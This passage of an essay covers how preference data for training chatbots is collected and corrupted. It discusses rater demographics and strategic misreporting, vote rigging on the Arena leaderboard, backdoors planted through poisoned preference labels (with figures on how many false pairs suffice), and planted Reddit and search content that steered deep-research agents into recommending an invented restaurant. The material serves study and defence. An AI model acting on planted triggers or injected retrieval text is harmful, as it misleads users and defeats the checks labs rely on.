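Keeping every rating gives the model more data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves one rating per reply and worked almost as well. The poor result for unanimous ratings may be partly due to a lack of data, since raters disagreed about 85% of the replies. A lab that pays for a diverse pool and then trains only on what everyone agrees about wastes most of its money. (Which rule it should use to combine conflicting views also depends on whether raters will try to exploit the rule, which is a separate problem.)

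In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 models, and weighted the results to match census data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

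Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so small differences in opinion could move them several places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a more secure lead, coming first overall and among older people in both countries. All three researchers work for Prolific, which earns money when labs decide they need better samples. Still, if age matters most, a pool like InstructGPT's, with three-quarters of its raters under 35, is skewed in an important respect.

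Forced choices can also make people seem more opposed than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark each of three replies as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one reply. For instance, people could reasonably accept two dates for the country's independence: 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A method that keeps only the winning reply teaches the model that the others are worse.

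Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as a sign of Malaysia's cultural variety, but it can't establish that. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved reply. The study shows that people are often content with several replies, but it doesn't show why.

### When a representative pool is the wrong aim

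Whether a dose of medicine is safe is a question of fact. If 90% of pharmacists but only 40% of the public would pick the correct one of two replies about a dose, a representative sample of the public trains the reward model to prefer the wrong reply. The move towards expert raters makes models more reliable on such questions. If a lab replaced its pharmacists with a cross-section of the public in order to represent people better, it would harm those people by making its model less reliable.

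Differences between groups may also be too small to matter on most prompts. With two equally large groups, a skewed pool's error is

error = (share of raters from the first group − 0.5) × (difference between the groups)

In the worked example, the error is 0.3 × 50 = 15 points. If the groups differed by 6 points instead of 50, the error would be 1.8 points, and the reward model would rank the replies wrongly only when the public was almost evenly divided. Reweighting would still reduce the lab's effective number of labels by more than a third.

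Some evidence suggests that differences between demographic groups are often small. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged what someone should do in everyday situations, with ten people judging each situation. All demographic groups chose the actions that expressed a given trait at about the same rate. But these rates are averages, so two groups could favour assertive behaviour equally often overall and still disagree about when it is appropriate.

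Demographic groups may also be the wrong way to divide people. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work which found that individual raters often differ more than groups do. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that some polarisation doesn't correspond to any possible grouping of the raters. Ali and colleagues' participants also often disagreed with others in their own group. A sample that matches the census on age, gender and ethnicity could therefore still miss a division that matters, such as between people who want a chatbot to be brief and people who want company. Random selection from the whole population would capture it, but labs mostly hire people who have signed up for paid online work.

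These objections are strongest for factual questions and weakest for questions of value, on which the groups in these studies differed most. Coyne recommends splitting the task this way. For the landlord's chatbot, housing lawyers could judge whether a letter is legal, and a balanced group of landlords and tenants could judge its tone. A representative group could also write general principles instead of labelling thousands of pairs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes one such experiment, Collective Constitutional AI. A model trained on principles from the public showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks.

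An ordinary preference pair doesn't allow this division of labour. A rater who picks one of two letters judges legality and tone at once, and the label doesn't show which decided the choice. To separate them, the lab has to ask two questions, pay two groups of people, and decide what to do when the letter people prefer is illegal.

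## Misreporting to steer the model

Suppose a lab hires a tenant to judge letters for the landlord's chatbot. For one case, she thinks the stern letter is better because the recipient has ignored three reminders about late rent. She picks the gentle letter anyway, because she expects the landlords in the pool to choose stern letters every time and wants to offset their influence on the model. This is strategic misreporting, which means stating a false preference to get a result one truly prefers.

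She misreports out of self-interest rather than carelessness or hostility, and she chooses her label based on how the lab will combine it with other people's. If the lab combined the labels differently, she might tell the truth.

A false label is worth the effort only to someone who cares how the model behaves. More people care as chatbots help users choose products and decide how to vote. A software company wants chatbots to recommend its product, and a campaigner wants them to describe a candidate favourably. Labs have an especially direct stake in public votes that rank their models.

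### Averages, medians and voting rules

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a reply from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6 each. If everyone is honest, the average is 5. If the first person says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 the first person wanted.

The other two can retaliate by each saying 9. The average is then 6, which is what they want, and the first person is already at 0 and can't go lower. The lab gets ratings of 0, 9 and 9 for a reply that everyone thinks deserves between 3 and 6.

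If the lab uses the median (the middle rating), the result is 6 whether the first person says 3 or 0. Someone whose honest rating is below the median can move it only by giving a rating above it, which pushes the median further from their honest rating. The disadvantage is that the median ignores how strongly people feel, so it would still be 6 if the first person honestly gave the reply a 0 because it was dangerous.

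Labs more often ask raters to choose between two replies. If the majority's choice simply won, nobody would have a reason to lie, because a false vote could only help the reply they like less. But a reward model puts all replies on one scale, so a label on one pair can affect how a third reply ranks.

Suppose five raters compare replies A, B and C. All five rank C last, but three prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. If they judge every pair honestly, B wins eight comparisons, A wins seven and C wins none. A reward model trained on these labels would rank B first. If the two who prefer A falsely claim that C is better than B, B's total falls to six and A comes first with seven. Counting wins this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that Conitzer and colleagues note is implicit in some standard training methods.

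No voting rule avoids the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, then either one person always decides the result or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options. It also doesn't apply to the median of ratings, because raters' preferences are limited there: everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number. A lab could also remove the incentive to lie by charging raters for their influence, or by following the ranking of one rater picked at random, though the second method ignores everyone else. The theorem doesn't establish how often lying helps a rater, or how much the rater would need to know to lie successfully.

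### Training methods that discourage lying

A method is strategyproof if no one can get a result they like better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues study such methods in a setting where each reply has measurable features, such as brevity and warmth, and each rater gives every feature a weight. A reply's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for it. The lab estimates each rater's weights from their labels, then looks for the model with the highest average value across all raters.

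Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both, and reply B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

| Weights the first rater reports | Apparent total value of A | Apparent total value of B | Lab's choice | True value to the first rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity 1, warmth 0 (honest) | 1.0 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 |
| Brevity 1, warmth −1 (false) | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 |

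The first rater gains by pretending to dislike warmth, and the second ends up with nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a rater can also gain from a similar lie when the method tries to please the least satisfied rater.

In the worst case, a single liar can destroy nearly all the value the lab could have achieved. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a hundred raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, and one more rater cares only about warmth, also with a weight of 1. Reply A scores 10 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Reply B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on warmth and 10.1 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the last rater claims to give bullet points a weight of 100, B appears to be worth 1,010 and A only 1,000. The lab chooses B, so the liar gains 0.1 and the others lose a total of 1,000.

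Raters can exaggerate like this even when they only choose between pairs, because more consistent choices imply a stronger preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. If a rater picks the bulleted reply 99% of the time instead of 73%, the estimated gap between the replies rises from 1 to about 4.6.

The example only works if the honest raters' preferences are weak compared with the largest weight the lab allows, and if the lab estimates each rater's weights separately. Labs usually pool everyone's labels instead, so one rater out of 101 would supply about 1% of the data and have roughly that much influence, except on subjects that few others label.

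Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable value. Suppose one of 40 raters always decides. That rater's favourite reply is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while their second choice is worth almost 1 to everyone. The lab then gets a total value of 1 instead of nearly 40.

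The researchers therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, which uses the median of the raters' weights for each feature. Suppose three raters give warmth weights of −1, 2 and 2. The mean is 1, so a lab that used the mean would make its model warm. If the first rater exaggerated to −7, the mean would fall to −1 and the lab would make the model cold. The median is 2 in both cases. Since the lab can only estimate the weights, it takes a range of plausible values and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable ones.

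This protection depends on strong assumptions:

- A reply's value to each rater is a weighted sum of features that the lab already knows.
- The lab can change one feature without affecting the others. The table above breaks this assumption, because the briefer reply is also the colder one.
- Each rater labels enough varied pairs for the lab to estimate all their weights. The limit on what a liar can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels from each rater.

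Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the best possible model as the lab adds raters and labels. That holds only if the median weight approaches the mean, which it won't do if opinion is lopsided. If 30% of raters give warmth a weight of 3 and 70% give it −1, the mean is 0.2 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The lab would build a cold model even though a warm one has the higher average value. The paper's results are purely mathematical, so they don't show how well the method works on a real language model.

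### Charging raters for their influence

Park and colleagues study raters who divide 100% between two replies according to how much they like each. One way to combine their answers is to take the lowest share that anyone gives each reply and rescale the two numbers to add up to 100%. If one rater prefers to give reply A 60% and everyone else prefers 20%, honest answers produce a result of 33% for A. If that rater claims 87% instead, the result is the 60% they wanted, no matter how many other raters there are.

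Their remedy comes from auction theory. Each rater pays an amount equal to the harm their report does to the other raters. Suppose a stern letter is worth $5 to a landlord, and a gentle one is worth $3 to each of two tenants. If they all report honestly, the gentle letter wins by $6 to $5. The landlord could win by claiming that the stern letter is worth $10, but would then owe the $6 that the tenants lost and get a letter worth only $5. If the stern letter really were worth $10 to the landlord, paying $6 would be worthwhile, and the stern letter would also be the better result for the group.

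Park and colleagues prove that a charge of this kind makes honest reporting each rater's best strategy, whatever the others report. (The bonuses discussed earlier encourage careful work, but a careful rater may still misreport strategically.) They suggest that a government agency could impose the charge as a tax, or that a company could build it into raters' pay. Their experiments did not test the charge. Raters would probably resent losing wages because their opinion had changed the result, and the lab would need to know how much money each result was worth to each rater.

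Two raters who cooperate can also avoid the charge. Suppose a second landlord joins, and each claims that the stern letter is worth $10. Either landlord's $10 would beat the tenants' $6 without the other's, so neither report changes the outcome on its own, and they get the stern letter without paying anything.

### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards are a good place to look for manipulation in practice, because the votes affect something valuable and the results are public. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to calculate a Bradley–Terry score for every model.

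According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its annualized revenue was $100 million in June, up from $30 million in January. It sells labs analysis based on visitors' feedback, and it gives them conversation data when it tests their unreleased models. A visitor's vote can therefore influence how a lab trains its models as well as how those models rank.

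To rig the votes, someone first has to find out which model wrote which reply. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple program could do this from word counts, with more than 95% accuracy for most models when the prompt was well chosen. The researchers then simulated an attacker who always votes for one model and skips the comparisons in which it doesn't appear. The attacker needed about 3,100 false votes to move Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first, and had to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast them because the model rarely came up.

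Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that skipping those comparisons is wasteful. All the scores are linked, so an attacker can also help a model by voting against its closest rival when the rival faces another model. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred such false votes were enough to raise a model's rank. The defences the researchers tried helped only partly.

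Both studies used simulations to avoid corrupting the real leaderboard. In January 2025, Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to rig it, although a skilled attacker might have escaped notice. The site already limited how many votes a visitor could cast and tried to detect bots and malicious users. After working with the researchers, the operators began adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. These measures make it harder for one person to vote under many names. That problem is separate from lying, and a rule that makes honesty the best policy for each voter can still fail if one person controls many accounts.

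A lab can also raise its score without any false votes by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of many is usually too high. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

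Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues report larger gains from simulations, but they give about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says that the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

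Both sides have an interest in the argument, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The operators are probably right that luck alone adds little in the long run, but new votes can only correct a score if they are for the same model. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives the likely explanation, which is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. Even if all the voters were honest, they were voting for a model that the public couldn't use.

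Private testing also gives a lab more data. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions instead of one, they collected 19.4% of Arena's prompts, up from 5.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, compared with 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models combined. In an experiment, training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related automatic test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI judge scores that test, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Even so, this suggests that a lab can learn to please Arena's voters without making its model much better in general.

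Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the score of any model tested before release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A lab that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the released version differs. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired. However, it did not adopt two of the main recommendations by Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private result and set a fixed limit on the number of private versions. Labs may still test several versions and withdraw the ones they don't like.

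### Does ignorance protect the data?

Paid raters know much less than Arena's voters. Most of them label pairs that someone else chose, don't know which lab is the client, and never see how one label changed the model. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to lie if they don't know what others prefer or how their answers will be combined.

Lying is risky for someone who has to guess what others think. In the ratings example, suppose the other two people had each given the reply a 1. An honest 3 would make the average 1.7, while a strategic 0 would make it 0.7, further from the 3 that the first person wanted. Claiming that C is better than B makes sense only for a rater who knows that B's main rival is A, and a rater who sees only B and C can't know this.

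A rater who supplies a small fraction of the labels also has very little to gain from misreporting, and could lose the job for giving answers that look wrong. Strategic lying by individual paid raters is therefore probably rare. Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Park and colleagues document a real case.

But some lies require almost no information. A rater who wants every chatbot to be kinder to tenants can always pick the gentler letter without knowing who the client is. Labs also can't rely on secrecy, because journalists have already linked rating projects to OpenAI and Meta. The move to expert raters may weaken the protection further. If a lab buys all its labels on tenancy law from a dozen lawyers, each supplies about 8%, and some may know each other.

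Raters' ignorance of the client and of their labels' effect protects the data much less against organised groups, because the members only have to follow the same instruction. Suppose a group of raters agrees to choose reply X every time, and 45% of the other raters honestly prefer X. The group can give X a majority if it makes up just over 9% of the pool, or four people out of 40. If only 20% of the others prefer X, the group has to be more than 37.5% of the pool. Groups can therefore change the result most easily on questions that divide people closely, which are often questions of taste or values.

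The median method doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee covers only one liar at a time. Suppose one rater badly wants brevity and slightly dislikes warmth, a second badly wants warmth and slightly dislikes brevity, and a third dislikes both. If all three are honest, two of the three oppose each feature, so the model is neither brief nor warm. If the first two agree to support each other's favourite feature, the model is both brief and warm, and each gets what they most wanted.

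An organised campaign can skew the pool of raters without anyone lying. For example, tenants' groups might encourage their members to sign up, and those members might label honestly. If the lab knows who the raters are, it can reweight their labels to correct the skew. If it instead removes raters who agree with each other unusually often, it may catch some conspirators, but it will also remove honest people with similar views.

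A lab that pays its raters can protect itself better against manipulation by checking their identities, choosing them at random from a larger pool, and deciding which pairs each of them sees. A site that invites anonymous visitors to bring their own prompts can't do most of this. Paid judgements should therefore be harder to manipulate than free public votes, provided that the lab or its vendor takes these steps.

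## Planted and poisoned data

The tenant who chose the gentle letter wanted a chatbot that was kinder to tenants, but someone who poisons training data by adding corrupt examples may want a dangerous one. Many attacks aim to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. The model then does what its makers trained it not to do. A lab that doesn't know the trigger can test the model at length without discovering the backdoor.

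### Raters, sellers and outsiders

A hostile rater takes a job labelling pairs of responses and gives some false labels on purpose. Vendors recruit thousands of people online and deliver their labels in bulk, so the lab may know a rater only by an ID number. Anonymity also hinders the attacker, because raters often don't know which lab will use their work.

A corrupt seller, a dishonest employee, or a hacker who gets into the seller's systems can change any number of labels after the raters have finished. If a dataset has passed through several companies, the lab may be unable to find out who changed it. Most dishonest sellers would presumably rather save money than sabotage a model, for instance by fraudulently passing off AI labels as human ones, but the lab has to trust them not to do either.

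An outsider needs neither a job nor a contract. They can write posts or buy votes on a forum, and if the platform licenses its archive, the lab receives these along with everything else. The more labs rely on a forum, the more an outsider can gain by planting something there. (Users who send false feedback to a chatbot are in a similar position.)

Buying data also has advantages over scraping it. A contract can require the seller to check the data, keep records and pay for any damage, while a lab that scrapes the web has nobody to ask how a post got there.

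### How many false labels an attack needs

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a hostile rater by planting a trigger and false labels in some of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs in Anthropic's 2022 preference data. With 212 pairs (0.5%) corrupted, the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer reply fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, even with 10% of the pairs corrupted.

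The chatbot trained with that reward model was much harder to corrupt. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, about 5% of the labels had to be false before the backdoor reliably reached the finished model. A smaller share was enough if training ran longer or the attack covered only one harmful topic.

Poisoning even 5% of the data may not take many people. For the harmlessness pairs, that is about 2,100 labels. Anthropic's raters averaged almost 1,500 comparisons each, so two of them could have supplied that many if they had labelled only harmlessness pairs.

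Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked direct preference optimisation, a training method that needs no reward model. In tests on three models with 7 billion parameters, they found that poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs could be enough for the attack to succeed if they picked the most influential pairs, which they identified using a model trained on the clean data. When they picked pairs at random, they had to poison 4–5%.

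The 0.5% figure also depends on how long the lab trains. Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of one model's replies from 1 to 5 when the trigger was present. After two passes through the data, the replies scored 2.1 with the chosen pairs and 2.0 with random ones. After five passes, they scored 3.4 and 2.3. Attacks without a trigger needed far more false labels. Reversing a chosen 25% of the labels did about as much harm as reversing a random 50%.

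Later papers often quote these low figures. *SAFER* (2025) also cites an attack that reversed only 0.3% of labels, again carefully chosen. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work as needing 1–5%. Its own backdoor responds to angry language in general rather than one fixed phrase, and works on angry messages that were not in the training data. A lab searching its data for a strange repeated word would therefore miss it.

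False labels scattered at random do much less damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models on the results. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved at 16% false labels in a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% in one with 2 billion. The damage also depends heavily on which labels are reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left both models largely intact, while reversing the 30% with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed what they had learned.

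### A fixed share or a fixed number

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported results that challenge the idea that a lab could protect itself by collecting more data. The figures above suggest this idea because they are all percentages. An attacker who needs 0.5% of the pairs has to corrupt 500 out of 100,000, but 5,000 out of a million.

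In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed the ordinary text with 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

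They found the same pattern when they trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. The number of corrupt examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and it made little difference whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. About 200 corrupt examples, roughly 2% of training sets of 8,000 to 13,000, were enough to plant a backdoor. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the trigger raised the share of harmful replies from 9–25% to 60–76%. Labs that replace human preferences with checkable tasks therefore still need to know where the tasks came from.

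By contrast, some research on preference pairs has found limits on poisoning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) reports that, in a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, an attacker who adds false pairs needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. Yang and colleagues studied attackers who reverse existing labels instead. In their simplified model, each reversal can shift the training by only a limited amount, so an attacker limited to a small enough number of reversals can't reach some targets.

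These findings may be compatible, because the amount of data an attacker has to corrupt depends on whether honest data contradict the attack. Suppose that when a user is panicking, honest raters prefer a gentle reply over a blunt one 60% of the time. To make the blunt reply win more often, an attacker has to reverse more than 100 labels if there are 1,000 such pairs, and more than 1,000 if there are 10,000. But no honest pair contains a secret trigger, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the attacker's data, however much other data the lab collects.

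The table shows how much this matters, using 250 as an example of a fixed number.

| Pairs in the dataset | False pairs needed at 0.5% | 250 false pairs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.25% |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 0.025% |
| 15 million | 75,000 | 0.0017% |

Small datasets, such as a set of legal judgements from a dozen lawyers, are the most exposed if attackers need to poison a fixed share of the data. If they need a fixed number of false pairs, a bigger dataset offers no protection and makes those pairs easier to hide.

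It isn't clear whether a backdoor in preference data requires a certain percentage of the labels or a fixed number of them. Souly and colleagues tested documents and sample replies, and they note that studies of preference data often give only the percentage. Rando and Tramèr's 5% might mean 5% of a dataset of any size, or about 2,100 labels regardless of size.

The backdoor in the 250-document experiment only made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers didn't test whether it would survive the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean text.

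### Marketing planted on Reddit

The best-documented cases of planted forum content come from marketers. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described a start-up whose founder posted screenshots of bot-controlled accounts replying all over Reddit. Marketers were then targeting Google's search results. They now also try to get chatbots to recommend their products, a practice they call generative engine optimisation.

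In May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said that companies selling these products had been secretly posting there so that chatbots would repeat the posts, according to *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026).

Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM creates Reddit posts for brands, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the posts within a day. Reddit later removed some of those posts, and she responds by publishing new ones. Some of her clients have set up their own subreddits, which makes them the moderators.

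Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found Reddit votes on sale for two cents each and estimated that lifting a planted post into the range that chatbots quote costs about 40 cents. It also points out that Reddit asks an account to prove that a person is behind it only when the company already suspects a bot.

According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), Reddit's automated systems caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter of 2026, and users' exposure to spam was 20% lower than a year before. Reddit looks for suspicious signs at account creation and uses language models to find coordinated activity. Volunteers still made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025. Social Media Today reports that Reddit was also removing almost two million inauthentic votes a day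 in mid-2026.

These numbers don't show how much gets through. Vijeh tried to measure it in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, using 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. The 5% of accounts with the most frequent brand mentions wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, the share was 31%. But on average, those accounts were as old as accounts in a comparison group and active in as many subreddits. They could belong to paid promoters who hide well or to people who like a particular brand.

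### Search results and training data

Most of this marketing targets live retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web and uses the pages it finds to write an answer. Retrieval doesn't change the model. The Reddit reports show chatbots citing planted posts, but none measures an effect on a model trained on those posts.

The danger is well established for retrieval. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI systems that run many searches and write a report with sources. Across 176 questions, three open systems drew 17–23% of their pages from sites where anyone can contribute, and the same few pages appeared repeatedly for different questions on a topic.

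The researchers altered the search results as they reached the systems, to avoid planting anything on the real web. In one test they added a sentence recommending an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to a Reddit result about food in Austin. The system then called it "highly recommended" in its report. Across topics, the search returned the altered result 57–76% of the time. When it did, adding as few as 13 words to that result got the invented name into 38–51% of reports. Multiplying these rates gives between a fifth and two-fifths of all reports. When the systems ignored every user-written page, the attack failed but the reports got worse.

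A planted post can affect retrieval within a day and stops doing so once a moderator removes it. To affect training, it has to be online when the lab collects the data and get past the lab's filters. The effect may then outlast the post, because deleting the post from Reddit doesn't remove what a model has learned from it.

A big brand's advertisements compete with thousands of honest opinions in the training data. A new supplement may have hardly any honest reviews, so advertisements could make up nearly all the training data about it. In this respect the supplement's name resembles a backdoor trigger, and a small number of posts might be enough to influence a model's answers about it. Nobody has yet shown this with real marketing.

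Planted votes affect alignment data more directly, since they can change which comment a lab treats as the better reply. At two cents each, 20 votes on each of 500 comments would cost $200, although Reddit would probably remove many of them. The Stanford dataset's rule of trusting later comments that outscore earlier ones would make this worse, because it would favor a late advertisement with bought votes.

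Labs that only want to train a reward model can avoid much of the problem by using old posts. Forums had spam long before chatbots, but nobody was writing posts in 2014 to influence ChatGPT, and moderators have had years to remove the spam. A live feed may include advertisements that nobody has removed yet.

### Checking who made each label

Provenance records list who made each label, when, through which company, and any later changes. They are most useful after a lab discovers an attack, because the lab can then remove everything from the same source and retrain. However, the seller usually writes the records. A digital signature can prove that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but the labels may have been false from the start.

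Public vote totals don't show which accounts voted, but the platform has that record. A lab could ask the platform to leave out votes from accounts it later suspended, and a licence could require this.

A cap on each contributor's labels limits how many false labels one person can supply. With 100,000 pairs and a cap of 200 labels each, an attacker needs three accounts to supply 500 false labels and 25 to supply 5,000. If 250 false labels are enough to poison a dataset of any size, the attacker needs only two accounts. The cap works only if the vendor makes sure that each account belongs to a different person. It also forces the lab to hire at least 500 raters, which gives a hostile person more chances to get in.

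Labs can also have different people write the prompts and rank the replies, as Rando and Tramèr suggest. In Anthropic's data, the same person did both jobs, so the rater they simulated could control the trigger as well as the label.

### Finding false labels among honest disagreements

Asking three people to judge each pair and taking the majority vote works well when honest raters agree. If 5% of raters are hostile and the lab assigns raters at random, only 0.7% of pairs will get two or more hostile raters.

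Majority voting works much less well on close calls. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer reply A. With three honest raters, A wins 65% of the time, but if one of the three is hostile and always picks B, A wins only 36% of the time. Wu found that false labels also do the most damage on close calls. Three raters cost three times as much as one, and a corrupt seller can falsify all three answers.

Filters that remove unusual labels have trouble distinguishing attacks from ordinary disagreement. Suppose an attacker planted 500 of a lab's 100,000 preference pairs, and the lab uses a tool that flags 39% of pairs, as the one in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* did. Even if the tool caught every planted pair, only about one in 78 flagged pairs would be part of the attack.

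A careful attacker may also design poisoned data to pass filters. According to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, common filters keep pairs that have a clear winner and well-written text, and the study's poisoned pairs have both.

Auditing a seller is difficult for the same reason. Suppose a lab draws 1,000 pairs at random and has trusted raters relabel them. If two honest raters agree on 72.6% of pairs, as OpenAI's did, the lab should expect 274 disagreements even if the seller's labels are honest.

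| Labels the seller reversed | Expected disagreements in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 274 |
| 0.5% | 276 |
| 10% | 319 |

Chance can easily move the number of disagreements by 20, so the audit would probably catch a seller who had reversed 10% of the labels but would not catch one who had reversed 0.5%. At 0.5%, the sample would contain about five reversed labels. Three or four of them would show up as disagreements, but they would look like the 273 or so honest ones.

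A lab that only measures how well its reward model predicts labels can miss even large-scale corruption. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by just 0.9 percentage points. Statistical tests detected the change, but they required training several models or having data known to be clean. A lab could get clean data by having its own staff label a small reference set.

Asking the seller's raters whether they stand by their labels might not expose poisoned labels. Wu had 50 people choose between replies and later, in 200 cases, showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time, and many explained why the rejected reply was better. An auditor should therefore show raters both replies again and hide the recorded choice.

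### How realistic the attacks are

The most efficient attacks assume a lot of access. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed the complete dataset and a model trained on it to choose the 0.5% of pairs they poisoned. The most influential pairs also differed between models, with almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two. A rater who sees one pair at a time and doesn't know which model the lab is training can't select pairs this way, so the 4–5% needed with random pairs is a better estimate of what that rater would have to poison.

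*The Alignment Illusion* calls an attacker's access to the raters "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact". Souly and colleagues likewise write that the practical feasibility of attacks through contractors is "less well studied".

But a corrupt seller has nearly all the access these experiments assume. It holds the whole dataset, can train an open model on it, and can change any label. The low percentages are therefore more relevant to sellers than to raters. A vendor worth billions of dollars would be foolish to risk its business by tampering with data, but one of its employees might do it, and a small company that resells data has less to lose.

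Outsiders have the least control over what enters a lab's preference data, but they are the only group discussed here known to be planting content on a large scale. So far, they mostly do it to sell things. A campaign to make a model dangerous would need different content, and marketers' success in getting a product cited is little evidence that such a campaign would work.

None of these studies documents a deliberate attack on preference data that a lab used to train a released model. A lab would have reasons not to disclose such an attack, and would probably miss it without looking carefully. Wu does describe an accidental scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. When the dataset's makers corrected the ratings, the preferred reply changed in nearly half of the examples. The error had gone unnoticed for months until someone found it by reading the data.

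## Whether labs can do without bought human judgement

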